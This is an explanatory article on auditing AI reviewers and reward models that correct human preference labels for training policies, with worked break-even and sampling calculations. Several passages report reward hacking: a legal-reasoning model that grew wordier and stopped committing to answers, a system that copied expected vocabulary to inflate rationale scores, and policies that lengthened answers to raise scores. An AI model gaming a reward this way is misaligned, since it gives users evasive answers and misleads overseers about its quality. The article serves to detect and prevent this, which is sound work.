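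A reviewer that reasons before giving its verdict isn't necessarily safer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained reviewers of several sizes to judge stories, some with written reasoning and others with only a verdict. The reasoning reviewers were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But when the reviewers were used to train policies, the verdict-only reviewers produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, judged by each policy's peak rating from a separate 32-billion-parameter model.

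In one run, the policy trained by a reasoning reviewer rose to 803 on Elo, the rating system used in chess, and then fell to 501. On the usual scale, a drop of that size means the separate model would pick the earlier policy's stories over the later ones about 85% of the time. The policy trained by the matching verdict-only reviewer peaked at 961.

The two kinds of reviewer also differed in training method, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The separate model had been trained on Reddit votes, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to choose a reviewer solely for its accuracy on fixed pairs.

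The symptoms may be easier to see in the answers than in the scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that was rewarded for surface features of good legal writing. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to an answer. The paper proves that never committing is the best strategy when a score rewards only surface features and doesn't penalise abstaining. A model with the same problem, asked about refinancing a mortgage, would list every consideration, cite several sources and never say whether refinancing is worth it.

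Explanations can also deteriorate this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a revised prompt raised a system's score for rationale quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the expected vocabulary and was no better at identifying defects.

Developers can retrain the reward model on human feedback about the policy's new answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the 2022 study found that this slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. Almost all of these results use one model as the "truth" for another, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of how fast a policy would move away from real raters.

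### When verdicts train the next reviewer

Reviewer verdicts are easy to produce, so a developer may be tempted to use them as labels for the next reviewer. The new reviewer is then trained to reproduce any small bias in those verdicts.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a developer has many pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair is in the reviewer's own style. Careful raters choose that answer half the time. The reviewer favours it by 0.2 in log-odds, and so chooses it 55% of the time. The developer then trains a policy on the reviewer's scores, with the stronger optimisation from the mortgage example (λ = 0.25). Before training, the policy uses the style half the time.

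In the second round, a new reviewer learns from the old one's verdicts and inherits its lean of 0.2. It also starts from the same language model, so it adds another 0.2. The policy then continues training from where it stopped.

| | Careful raters choose the style | Reviewer chooses the style | Policy uses the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | – | 50% |
| After round 1 | 50% | 55% | 69% |
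| After round 2 | 50% | 60% | 92% |

Training multiplies the policy's odds of using the style by e^(lean/λ), which is 2.2 in the first round and 5.0 in the second. Even if the new reviewer added no lean of its own, the policy would use the style 83% of the time, because it would train on the same lean twice. If considered judgements replaced half of the old verdicts, the policy would still use it 88% of the time. Most of the remaining lean would be the new reviewer's own, which better training labels alone wouldn't remove in this example.

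Li and colleagues have some evidence that a lean can survive an extra generation. When a student trained on a judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student, the leakage score was still 19.3% to 22.3%, compared with 23.6% for one generation. But those students learned from written answers. Labels alone passed on much less of the lean in their one-generation test, so the example may be pessimistic in assuming that the new reviewer inherits all of it.

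A reviewer can also influence its successor through people. Raters who see its verdicts tend to rely on them too much, and their labels then count as human judgements in the next training set. Suppose 80% of raters would choose A on their own. If the reviewer recommends B and a quarter of all raters follow it, A's share drops to 60%. The new labels would make the reviewer look more accurate than it is.

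At the extreme, people stop labelling and a model supplies every judgement, perhaps by applying a written standard. Raychev and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. They trained the large model on Reddit votes, the smaller reviewers on the large model's judgements, and the policies on the smaller reviewers' judgements. The large model agreed with the votes on 79% of the test pairs, and one of the smaller reviewers agreed with the large model on 83%. Based on these two figures alone, the smaller reviewer could agree with the votes on anywhere from 62% to 96% of pairs, or about 69% if the two models' errors were independent. A developer who checked each model only against the one before it would see the 83% and might never learn how often the smaller reviewer agreed with the votes.

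This loop can look like progress, because successive reviewers agree with each other more often and raters who see their verdicts dispute fewer of them. The gap between reviewer and raters shows up only when raters judge carefully without seeing what the reviewer chose.

### When the raters change

The gap can also grow while the reviewer stays the same, because people's considered judgements change. Sometimes the facts change, as when a participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study learned that a workplace policy was no longer in force. Raters may also change their standards after seeing more answers. Suppose 80% of careful raters at first prefer any mortgage answer that lists the fees. After they see several invented lists, some also want a source, and only 50% still prefer an answer that lists the fees without one. A reviewer trained on the earlier judgements will still favour that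 answer 80% of the time, so the gap has grown by 30 percentage points.

Working conditions are another possible cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that contractors may move between labelling harmful content and ranking AI answers, and carry the strain of the first job into the second. This hypothesis is still untested, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking answers.

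Whether the developer should retrain the reviewer depends on why the raters' judgements changed. If the raters have learned that some fee lists are invented, the reviewer is out of date and needs retraining. If they are exhausted, their old judgements may be better, and retraining would teach the reviewer to copy the effects of exhaustion. The gap between the reviewer and the raters is the same size either way, so the developer has to find out what changed for the raters.

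When raters start judging differently, for instance after new instructions or a change of contractor, their disagreement with the reviewer typically jumps across unrelated topics at about the same time. It should also rise on old pairs, whose answers haven't changed. If the policy is exploiting the reviewer instead, careful raters should still agree with the reviewer on the old pairs, and the new disagreements should mostly concern the policy's latest answers.

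## Testing a reviewer before and during use

A reviewer can fix most of the wrong labels it meets and still leave a dataset worse than before, if few labels were wrong to begin with. A developer should therefore test it on the kind of ratings it will correct, roughly in this order:

1. Hold out considered judgements that the reviewer never saw, and compare its verdicts with them.
2. Try much simpler methods on the same pairs.
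3. Have people re-rate the pairs it overturned, and some it left alone, without telling them which are which.
4. Train policies with and without the reviewer, and have careful raters compare their answers.
5. Repeat the checks on fresh answers from each new policy.

The first three steps can rule out a bad reviewer fairly cheaply. Only the fourth can show that a reviewer improves the policy.

### The break-even point

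Suppose 75% of quick labels are right, meaning that they match the considered judgement, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong labels but spoils 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 labels, the reviewer corrects 150 and spoils 75, so the share of right labels rises to 82.5%. If 90% of the 1,000 labels had been right at the start, the same reviewer would correct 60 and spoil 90, and the share would fall to 87%.

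Let c be the share of labels that start out right, f the share of wrong labels the reviewer fixes, and s the share of right labels it spoils. Then

share right afterwards = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)f

This is larger than c when (1 − c)f is larger than cs, which means

c < f/(f + s)

With f = 0.6 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. Halving s to 0.05 would raise it to 92%, while raising f to 0.8 would raise it only to 89%. When most labels are already right, spoiling fewer of them helps more than catching a few more mistakes.

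In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same threshold for a language model that marks answers right or wrong. Their example judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw score overstates the share of right answers when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%.

### Held-out judgements and simple baselines

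The held-out judgements should be a random sample from questions that do not appear in the reviewer's training data. Developers also need to keep the pairs in the final test separate from those they use to adjust the reviewer's prompt or thresholds. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that this separation is rare in systems that use a language model as a judge.

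Baselines for the reviewer include unchanged labels, a fixed deduction for length, a majority vote of three quick raters, and an off-the-shelf language model's own choice. Such methods can be surprisingly hard to beat. On the Politifact questions, for example, it was hard to do better than always answering 50%.

A few hundred pairs may be too few to show whether the reviewer is better than a baseline. Suppose that out of 300 pairs, the reviewer is right and a length rule wrong on 40, while the length rule is right and the reviewer wrong on 25. The reviewer's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, but two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

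Statisticians have also developed formal tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator and accepts the model if it does better than at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a panel's agreement falls when the model joins it. This test works even if different people labelled different items, and about 100 items are often enough.

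The human panel used to test a reviewer must consist of careful raters, because hasty raters could pass a reviewer that shares their bias. The *AltRA-Test* paper warns that the test can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators, and that a pass means little if the annotators barely agree with one another.

High agreement with people doesn't make it safe to analyse the verdicts as if they were human ratings. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on raw judge scores too often found differences that didn't exist. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", possibly because a judge with a small bias and little random error gives narrow confidence intervals around a slightly wrong value. Arawjo recommends correcting the scores with at least 15 human labels, as in prediction-powered inference. As a rule of thumb, the squared correlation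 between judge and people should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using.

Fifteen labels is a bare minimum, and precise estimates need far more. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human labels. That example is unusually easy because the corrected score comes to zero. By their variance formula, the same judge with a raw score of 50% would need nearly 900 labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers.

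### Re-rating the overturned pairs

Every overturn either fixes a wrong label or spoils a right one, so the reviewer improves the labels only if more than half of its overturns are correct. The developer can check directly whether the reviewer is past this break-even point by having careful raters judge its overturns. In the earlier example, the raters would uphold 67% of the overturns if 75% of the labels started out right, and 40% if 90% did.

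Suppose the developer draws 200 overturned pairs at random. Raters study each one slowly and uphold 120 of the overturns, which is 60%. A 95% interval for the true rate, by Wilson's formula, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 53% to 67%. Every 100 overturns therefore add a net of about 20 correct labels, though the true gain could be anywhere from 6 to 33. Smaller audits give wider intervals. Raychev and colleagues use the same formula for their follow-up with a second judge, where one kind of policy won 42 of 80 comparisons, which gives an interval of 42% to 63%.

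The raters shouldn't know the original label, the reviewer's verdict, or whether the label was overturned. If the audit includes only pairs with overturned labels, the raters will soon guess that, so the developer should mix in pairs with unchanged labels and randomise the order of the answers.

A single slow rating per pair makes a good reviewer look worse than it is. If careful raters split 80 to 20 on a typical pair, one rater will uphold a correct overturn only 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a majority of three.

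In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) used three raters per pair to build a test set for models that read images. They offered experts $250 an hour. At that rate, three half-hour ratings for each of 200 pairs would cost $75,000. They dropped pairs on which all three raters disagreed or most saw a tie. An audit should keep those pairs and count them separately, because a reviewer has little reason to overturn a label when careful people see no difference.

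### When 90% agreement hides a lean

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, and raters choose the longer answer 500 times. A reviewer overturns 100 labels, so it agrees with the raters on 90% of pairs. If 50 of those changes favour the longer answer and 50 favour the shorter one, the longer answer still wins 500 times. If all 100 favour the longer answer, it wins 600 times, and the agreement rate is still 90%. In the second case, with the stronger optimisation used earlier (λ = 0.25), a policy that started with an even mix would give the longer answer 84% of the time.

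A lean in the overturns isn't necessarily a fault. A reviewer meant to correct hasty raters' liking for long answers ought to overturn mostly towards shorter ones. So the developer should tabulate the overturns by kind and record how often careful raters upheld each kind. The 200 audited pairs might break down like this:

| Kind of overturn | Audited | Upheld | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
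| From longer answer to shorter | 140 | 98 | 70% | 62–77% |
| From shorter answer to longer | 60 | 22 | 37% | 26–49% |
| Topic: money | 80 | 60 | 75% | 65–83% |
| Topic: health | 70 | 42 | 60% | 48–71% |
| Topic: personal relationships | 50 | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| Label from a new rater | 110 | 77 | 70% | 61–78% |
| Label from an experienced rater | 90 | 43 | 48% | 38–58% |

Here the reviewer does harm when it overturns a rating in favor of a longer answer, and probably also when it overturns ratings on questions about personal relationships. It does well at correcting new raters but may not help with experienced ones, perhaps because their labels are already close to the break-even point.

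These groups overlap, so the developer can't treat each row as a separate cause. For example, experienced raters may handle more of the questions about relationships. In a table of 20 groups, one or two will probably look unusual by chance, so the developer should take a new sample from any group with a surprising result before changing the reviewer.

### Checking the labels that didn't change

A developer can estimate how many mistakes the reviewer missed by checking some of the pairs it left unchanged, since the overturned pairs don't include those mistakes. Suppose the reviewer overturned 2,000 of 10,000 labels and exactly 60% of those changes were right, as in the audit. It then fixed 1,200 labels and made 800 correct ones wrong. The developer also has raters judge 200 of the 8,000 unchanged pairs, and they disagree with 30 of the labels, or 15%. That implies about 1,200 missed mistakes,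 with a plausible range of roughly 860 to 1,650.

The developer can now work out all the quantities in the break-even formula. The dataset started with about 2,400 wrong labels, so 76% of its labels were right. The reviewer fixed half of the wrong labels and spoiled 10.5% of the right ones. The break-even point is therefore 83%, and the final share of right labels is 80%.

This sample is also the only one that can reveal mistakes the reviewer shares with the raters, since it never overturns those labels.

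### How well benchmark scores predict the policy

Neither better labels nor a high score on a public benchmark guarantees a better policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) called a full training run the gold standard for testing a reward model but found it prohibitively expensive, so they built a cheaper benchmark and checked it against people's preferences among trained policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains.

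Newer evidence suggests that benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance better in best-of-N selection than in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they picked from 16 candidates. When 17 reward models were used to train policies with reinforcement learning, the benchmark identified the weak ones, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. This held only if the reward model and policy were closely related and had been trained on similar prompts. Otherwise the policies were much worse, even with some of the top-scoring reward models.

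Even the best-of-N result may not hold for every kind of preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on three tests of personalised preferences had rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.26 with best-of-N results, and 0.03 to 0.37 with reinforcement learning results.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to supply the "true" scores. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the language models predicted the improvement markedly better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, so developers have good reason to hold out judgements of their own prompts for testing.

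Shang and colleagues explain part of the gap by showing that some errors do no harm. During training, an answer generally becomes more likely only if its score is above the policy's current average. If the average is 0.5, a reviewer that scores a bad answer at 0.3 and a good one at 0.2 has ranked them wrongly, but training generally won't make either answer more likely. They therefore stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error when all the worse answers scored below the average. This usually improved the predictions, but not enough to make them reliable.

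A reviewer can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with almost identical scores on three benchmarks. One produced a policy that kept improving, and the other produced a policy that collapsed. On one of the benchmarks, 59% of correct verdicts from the model whose policy collapsed had unsound explanations, compared with 40% from the other model. One such explanation praised bullet points when the real difference was empathy.

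Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if its explanation was also sound. This stricter score correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The exact figures are uncertain because the study seems to include only about seven reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the others against them. Still, reading a sample of explanations takes little effort, and an auditor can do it after giving a blind verdict.

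### Comparing policies

For the policy test, the developer starts from one model and trains two policies on the same prompts with the same KL penalty, one using the uncorrected quick ratings and the other using the reviewer's corrections. A third policy, trained on extra quick labels that cost as much as the reviewer, would show whether the money was better spent on more labels. Careful raters then compare the policies' answers blind. The reviewer shouldn't judge this test, because one of the policies was trained on its corrections.

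If raters prefer the reviewer-trained policy on 220 of 400 prompts, its win rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 60%. This interval accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs. Shang and colleagues averaged three runs for each combination, which seems a sensible minimum.

Which reviewer produces the better policy can depend on when policy training stops. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the policy fell from its peak to 501, and by then a policy trained by a less accurate, off-the-shelf reviewer was at 542. The reviewer version also matters, since one saved partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Developers should therefore save several versions of both the reviewer and the policy and compare the policies at several points.

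Ratings alone can miss obvious defects. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak began with the same line. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. Checking for length and repeated phrases takes a few minutes and may explain a win that looks too good.

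### Repeating the test on each new policy

A reviewer's error rates are measured on one set of answers and may not hold for a new policy's answers. Suppose the new answers are closer in quality, and the reviewer now fixes 40% of wrong labels and spoils 15% of right ones. Its break-even point, the share of right quick labels above which it does more harm than good, falls from 86% to 73%. If 75% of the quick labels are still right, the reviewer now lowers that share to about 74%, where it previously raised it to 82.5%.

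Old error rates often can't replace new human ratings after a policy has been trained on the reviewer's scores, because this training tends to produce answers the reviewer misjudges. The method of Lee and colleagues stays accurate when the share of right answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. A fresh audit should include new answers, along with a few old pairs to show whether the raters' own standards have changed.

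### When to return a case to people

The reviewer can refer uncertain cases to a careful human rater. If it estimates a probability p that the quick label is wrong, the risk of error is p if it keeps the label and 1 − p if it overturns it. Suppose a careful half-hour rating costs $6 and the developer would pay $20 to avoid one wrong label. Referring the pair is then worthwhile when both risks exceed 6/20, or 30%. The reviewer should therefore keep the label when p is below 30%, overturn it when p is above 70%, and refer the pair when p is in between.

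The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, which the audits can check. Some cases should go to people whatever the reviewer's confidence:

- The verdict changes when the two answers swap places.
- The pair belongs to a group in which audits haven't shown that raters uphold more than half of the overturns.
- The reviewer can't point to a factual mistake, so the disagreement may be about taste.

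Liu and colleagues used a graded version of this idea to choose which Skywork pairs the language models should relabel. For each human-checked pair, they fetched up to eight similar pairs if the reward model chose the wrong answer, four if it gave the right answer a probability of 60%, and one if it gave the right answer 90%. A developer could use the same rule to decide which pairs people should check.

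### When to retrain or withdraw the reviewer

Developers should set the thresholds before they see the results, because it is easy to make excuses for a reviewer that took months to build. With 200 audited overturns, raters must uphold at least 114 for the whole interval to lie above 50%. If they uphold 86 or fewer, the whole interval lies below 50%, and the reviewer should stop overturning labels at once.

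If between 87 and 113 overturns are upheld, the developer should take a second sample rather than withdraw the reviewer. Even if the true rate of upheld overturns is 60%, about one audit in six will fall below 114 by chance, and a developer who audits monthly has roughly a 90% chance of getting such a result at least once a year. When the two samples are pooled, 220 upheld overturns out of 400 are enough to pass. Until the pooled result is known, the reviewer can refer doubtful cases to people without overturning any.

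Retraining makes sense when the failures have an identifiable cause that new examples can fix, such as a topic the reviewer rarely saw or a fact that has changed. Based on the audit table, the developer might collect considered judgements about personal relationships and let the reviewer keep correcting answers about money. The developer then needs a new set of held-out judgements to test the retrained reviewer, because the failures that prompted the retraining are now part of its training data.

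Withdrawing the reviewer is the better choice if a second sample still doesn't show that the rate is above 50%, or if careful raters prefer the policy trained without the reviewer. It can also be right when the reviewer itself hasn't become worse. For example, if better instructions raise the accuracy of the quick labels from 75% to 90%, a reviewer with a break-even point of 86% will now do more harm than good. The developer can withdraw the reviewer only if they have kept the raters' original labels and the last policy trained without the reviewer's corrections.
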